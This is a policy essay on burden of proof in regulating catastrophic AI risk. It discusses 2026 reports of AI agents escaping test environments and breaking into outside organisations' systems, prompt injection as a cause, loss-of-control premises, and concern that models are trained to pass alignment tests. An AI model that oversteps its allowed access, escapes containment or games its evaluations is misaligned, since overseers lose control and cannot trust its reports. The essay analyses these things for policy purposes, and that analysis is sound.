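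Delay can also be dangerous. While a careful company waits, a pandemic might spread that its system could have helped to stop, or a careless rival might take the lead. If blocking the system brings a 2 per cent chance of a disaster as bad as L, and L is still 99 times B, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Bengio grants that slowing down has drawbacks, such as a later cure for cancer, but thinks they are worth accepting to avoid a risk of everyone dying. This answers the objection about lost benefits well, but it is less convincing if the delay itself might cause a catastrophe.

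A block may also fail to prevent the harm, because a developer in another country releases something similar. If blocking prevents the loss only one time in ten, the threshold becomes B / (B + 0.1 × L), or about 9 per cent. Druzin and colleagues say that our ability to contain the spread of AI is limited. This supports their call for international cooperation but weakens the case for any one country acting alone.

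Cheaper measures can be justified at a much lower probability of danger. Suppose a reporting rule costs a hundredth of B, whether or not the system is dangerous, and averts the loss in one out of ten cases where it is. The rule is worth having if the probability of danger is above about 0.1 per cent, which is lower than either group's median in the tournament. Asking whether "the burden" for AI regulation is high or low is therefore too vague, because the answer depends on what the regulation would cost and how well it would work.

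### A prima facie case from the summer of 2026

Since the formula can't show that a danger exists, people who warn of one need evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their constraints during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to EconoTimes' *How an OpenAI safety test became a real-world cyberattack* (2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists five known cases from that July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations. In a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent.

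By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that people become unable to stop or correct an AI system. A short case for this risk could use these incidents as follows.

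| Premise | Support from the incidents | What would rebut it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers set | Strong: the Hugging Face break-in and the Institute's 10 runs | Records showing that the agents had permission | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Developers can't reliably stop them in time | Fairly strong: agents reached outside organisations | Independent tests in which capable agents try to get out and fail | Whether better security would be enough |
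| A more capable agent that escaped could cause mass death | Weak: the break-in shows skill at hacking | Good evidence that every route to mass death needs help that people would refuse | Any particular route from a break-in to mass death |
| Developers will build such an agent before they can contain it | Weak: OpenAI had to pause twice | Containment improving faster than capability, or developers waiting until it does | When such an agent will exist, if ever |

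The cause of the incidents matters for the first premise. One of the main causes Cross lists is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. If that explains most of the cases, they are evidence of poor security more than of agents resisting control. The OpenAI models were also taking a hacking test, so their developers wanted them to break into systems, though not into Hugging Face's. But a system can do harm outside its test environment without trying to escape, and the developers failed to contain it in either case.

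Some coverage overstated the pattern. Benedict Collins wrote in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* that it seemed as if every frontier model had broken free. Five disclosed cases don't show that, though companies may not have disclosed every case. The Institute's 8 per cent is more informative because the total includes runs in which nothing went wrong, but test runs aren't a sample of everyday use.

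The first two premises are strong enough to require an answer from any developer who says its agents are safe to test or release. The developer should produce its records, explain the failure and let outsiders test the repair. If it produces nothing, we can reasonably conclude that it can't contain its agents. The case for catastrophic risk is prima facie only in the weaker sense that the evidence permits the conclusion without requiring it. That case depends mostly on the third premise, whose main support comes from general arguments like Bengio's, which people were making well before 2026. The ARI letter therefore goes too far in saying that catastrophic risk "should now be clear" from the incidents and from whistleblowers' accounts.

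The incidents weaken one earlier reply. Richards and colleagues relied on people being able to step in before an AI became dangerous, but in these cases agents crossed a boundary that their developers were supposed to be guarding. Stopping an agent from breaking into a company is a different task from noticing that someone has automated every mine and chip factory, so the incidents don't refute their argument. But the argument now needs some evidence that people would act in time.

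### Arguing about priors instead

Some people in online discussions would rather have each side state and justify its prior than assign a burden of proof. A prior is the probability someone starts from before looking at the evidence in dispute. In an argument about pausing AI development, one person might start from how rarely we have had good reason to pause a new technology. Another might compare AI to a meteor heading for Earth and want a pause unless evidence shows that pausing is unnecessary. A third might start from what experts say in polls. They would then have to argue about which starting point is best, whereas telling someone that the burden is theirs can end the conversation.

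Each side could choose whichever prior suits it and claim that neither has won, so the proposal works only if people also defend their priors. It works best for the general claim about catastrophic risk, because people can keep revising their beliefs about it for years. It helps less with a decision that has a deadline. If the company and its critic are still debating their priors on the day of the release, the agent goes on sale unless the company already has to persuade a regulator first.

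## Whom do current laws, bills and company policies require to prove it?

Neither EU nor American law yet makes a company persuade a regulator that a general-purpose AI model is safe before releasing it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a rule. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limit was 1 in 100,000, both for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control. The proposal drew partly on the nuclear industry, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor designers can add up known failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

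### Safety cases

A developer could try to meet such a requirement with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's board decides. All of these parties start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and it can't go ahead if it proves nothing.

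Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to anyone with a free account, and claims that it can't help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. As evidence, the company reports that 30 students who planned the work with the chatbot did no better than 30 who used a search engine. A reviewer objects that the company tested the chatbot alone, while real users will connect it to laboratory-planning software. The company then has to repeat the test with the software or restrict what users can connect, and the reviewer doesn't have to show that the combination is dangerous.

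The standard of proof could be very high. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A test on 60 students can't come close to showing that the risk is below that threshold, so the proof would depend mostly on the argument connecting the test results to the threshold.

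Companies and governments have since adopted parts of this. By the time Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for handling severe risks, and four had done so. A safety case goes further because it must explain why following the plan makes a particular system safe enough. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, but they don't have to wait for the Office to agree.

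Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a rule that would make a company halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Strict auditors would therefore reject every such case, but Westover expects that pressure to continue development would lead to lenient auditors, and that companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He prefers rules that don't require proof about any particular model, such as a ban on using models for AI research until they are six months old.

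This is a serious objection to adopting safety cases now. A burden of persuasion protects people only if the decision-maker is willing to rule against the party that has it.

### The EU's presumptions

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a rebuttable presumption to decide which developers have extra duties. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must then test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

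A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands. The provider therefore has the burden of persuasion on this question, so the presumption is closer to the kind Morgan favoured than to Thayer's bursting bubble.

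A provider that fails to disprove the classification can still sell its model as long as it carries out the extra duties, but the Commission has to find a reason to intervene further. If the Commission's own evaluation later raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk and fine the provider if it refuses. If neither side proves its case, the model stays on the market under closer supervision.

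The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts the burden further, but only after someone has suffered harm. It covers software, including AI systems, and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose an insulin pump uses an AI model to set the dose, and an overdose puts a patient in hospital. She cannot inspect the model, but if she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that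 it caused the overdose if overdoses are typical of such a defect.

The manufacturer may instead hand over everything, but the model may be so complex that her experts still can't explain what went wrong. If this makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If neither side produces anything, she loses because she hasn't made even a plausible claim.

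These rules deal well with the problem that one side holds the information, which Judge Weeramantry saw in the French nuclear tests. They would help much less with a catastrophe, because no company could compensate millions of victims and a court can't award damages for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish information. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. All developers covered by the law must publish a report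 with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

Under SB 53, developers have what evidence law calls a burden of production, but they don't have to persuade anyone. A company could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it exactly and release its model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but has to prove that the company broke the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. If nobody proves anything, the model stays on sale. SB 53 is close to what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and it helps arguments about risk mainly by giving outsiders something to check.

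### Who would have to go to court in Washington?

Three federal proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model, but they place the burden of proof differently. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Senate negotiators are discussing a third bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) outlines it, drawing on reporting by Reuters.

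| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court | The developer, to overturn an order | The Commerce Department, to get one | The developer, to challenge a block |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence" for its order, at a hearing inside the department | A foreseeable and imminent risk, to a federal judge | No published standard |
| What happens to the model in the meantime | The order restricts or suspends it | It stays available unless a judge orders otherwise | Unclear |
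| What happens if nobody proves anything | The order lapses within 45 days | The model stays available | Unclear |

The two bills with written text use nearly the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. They differ mainly in who must act first and how closely a judge reviews the government's reasons.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's release of a model, such as one that could help someone bring down a power grid, after a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order, and would have to share the information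 behind it.

This burden on the government is less substantial than it looks, because the secretary would also appoint the hearing officer and make the final determination, so the Commerce Department would be judging its own evidence. The bill's definitions don't cover "adequate evidence". A court generally couldn't review the order until the secretary made it final, which could take 45 days, and could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The company would then have to show that the secretary acted unreasonably, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak. The company's main protection is that a final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

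The FRONTIER Act also borrows from safety cases. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model the verifier had approved fell short, the verifier would lose its licence unless it could show that it had pointed out the failure and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. But an injured person who sued the verifier would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

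Under Anthropic's draft, the same officials would have to petition a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, they would need to make a detailed case separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. So the government would have the burden of persuasion from the start, and would have to persuade a judge with no special knowledge of AI.

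Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft tells the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public (B in the formula for deciding whether to block a system), but not how the public would suffer without one (L). This omission could change the outcome of a close case, but its effect is limited because a judge would hear about possible deaths when deciding whether the risk was real. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that because evaluators would certify themselves, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

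Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. But he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft to the emergency procedures for workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, and described the aim as a petition *backed by* an evaluator's assessment. That description is hard to reconcile with Hashim's account of the text.

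Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison. He says that even the workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without notifying the company, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the evaluator a company picks will probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge, and it might not be able to get the evidence to do so.

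Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Mowshowitz calls that episode terrible and ad hoc, but concludes that the government needs a formal power that companies can quickly challenge. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide this, since emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Its weak point in preventing abuse is that a company's challenge wouldn't reach a judge quickly.

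Senate negotiators, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, are discussing a power to block models combined with a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They have also considered letting the commerce secretary ask a company to prove that it took reasonable precautions. This would be a burden of production if the company only had to hand over its evidence, but a burden of persuasion, and close to a safety case, if the secretary could block a model because the evidence was unconvincing.

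None of these proposals is law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Stan reported in mid-September that the Senate negotiators had published no text. Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite the provisions in its draft that override state laws. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by then will expire.

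### Amodei's principles

The same day, Anthropic's chief executive took a different position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton quotes him as saying that the government should be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".

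Both parts of that sentence differ from his company's draft. A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, and an agency can run an administrative process without first petitioning a judge. The sentence doesn't specify who would have to prove that the risk was unacceptable, or how strong the proof would have to be. Whether the power was usable would depend on those details.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Victims would have to prove more under this standard than under the EU's directive. The patient with the insulin pump would have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, not just that the pump was defective.

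Critics objected to an earlier step in Amodei's argument, his claim that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Anyone who uses the claim to justify continuing to build more capable systems should give reasons for it, and Anthropic's good intentions aren't a reason to think that the methods will work.

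### Companies as their own judges

Until Congress acts, American companies mostly decide for themselves whether their models are too dangerous. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. In May 2025 it applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule it out, although it hadn't established that the model could give such help. The safeguards included filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

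Anthropic in effect presumed that the model was dangerous until its own tests showed otherwise, so uncertainty led to more protection. That is the right default if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. But the company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it released the model on the same day without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

A more recent threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

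Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

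Other outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company had already observed enough acceleration to meet its threshold. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up too. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would partly show others how to do it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

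In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that debates about auditing companies' safety claims are premature, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a capable system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks companies and outside investigators most urgently need to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

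Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, and bring in scientists who don't profit from going faster. It would also let readers judge the evaluators. If an evaluator only announces that a company's safeguards are adequate, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or just friendly to the company. Cotra, who works with METR, cites its report on the Hugging Face break-in as an example of publishing enough to judge. METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but she says a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Few company safety claims allow that, and a critic who has the burden of proving one wrong may have no evidence to use.
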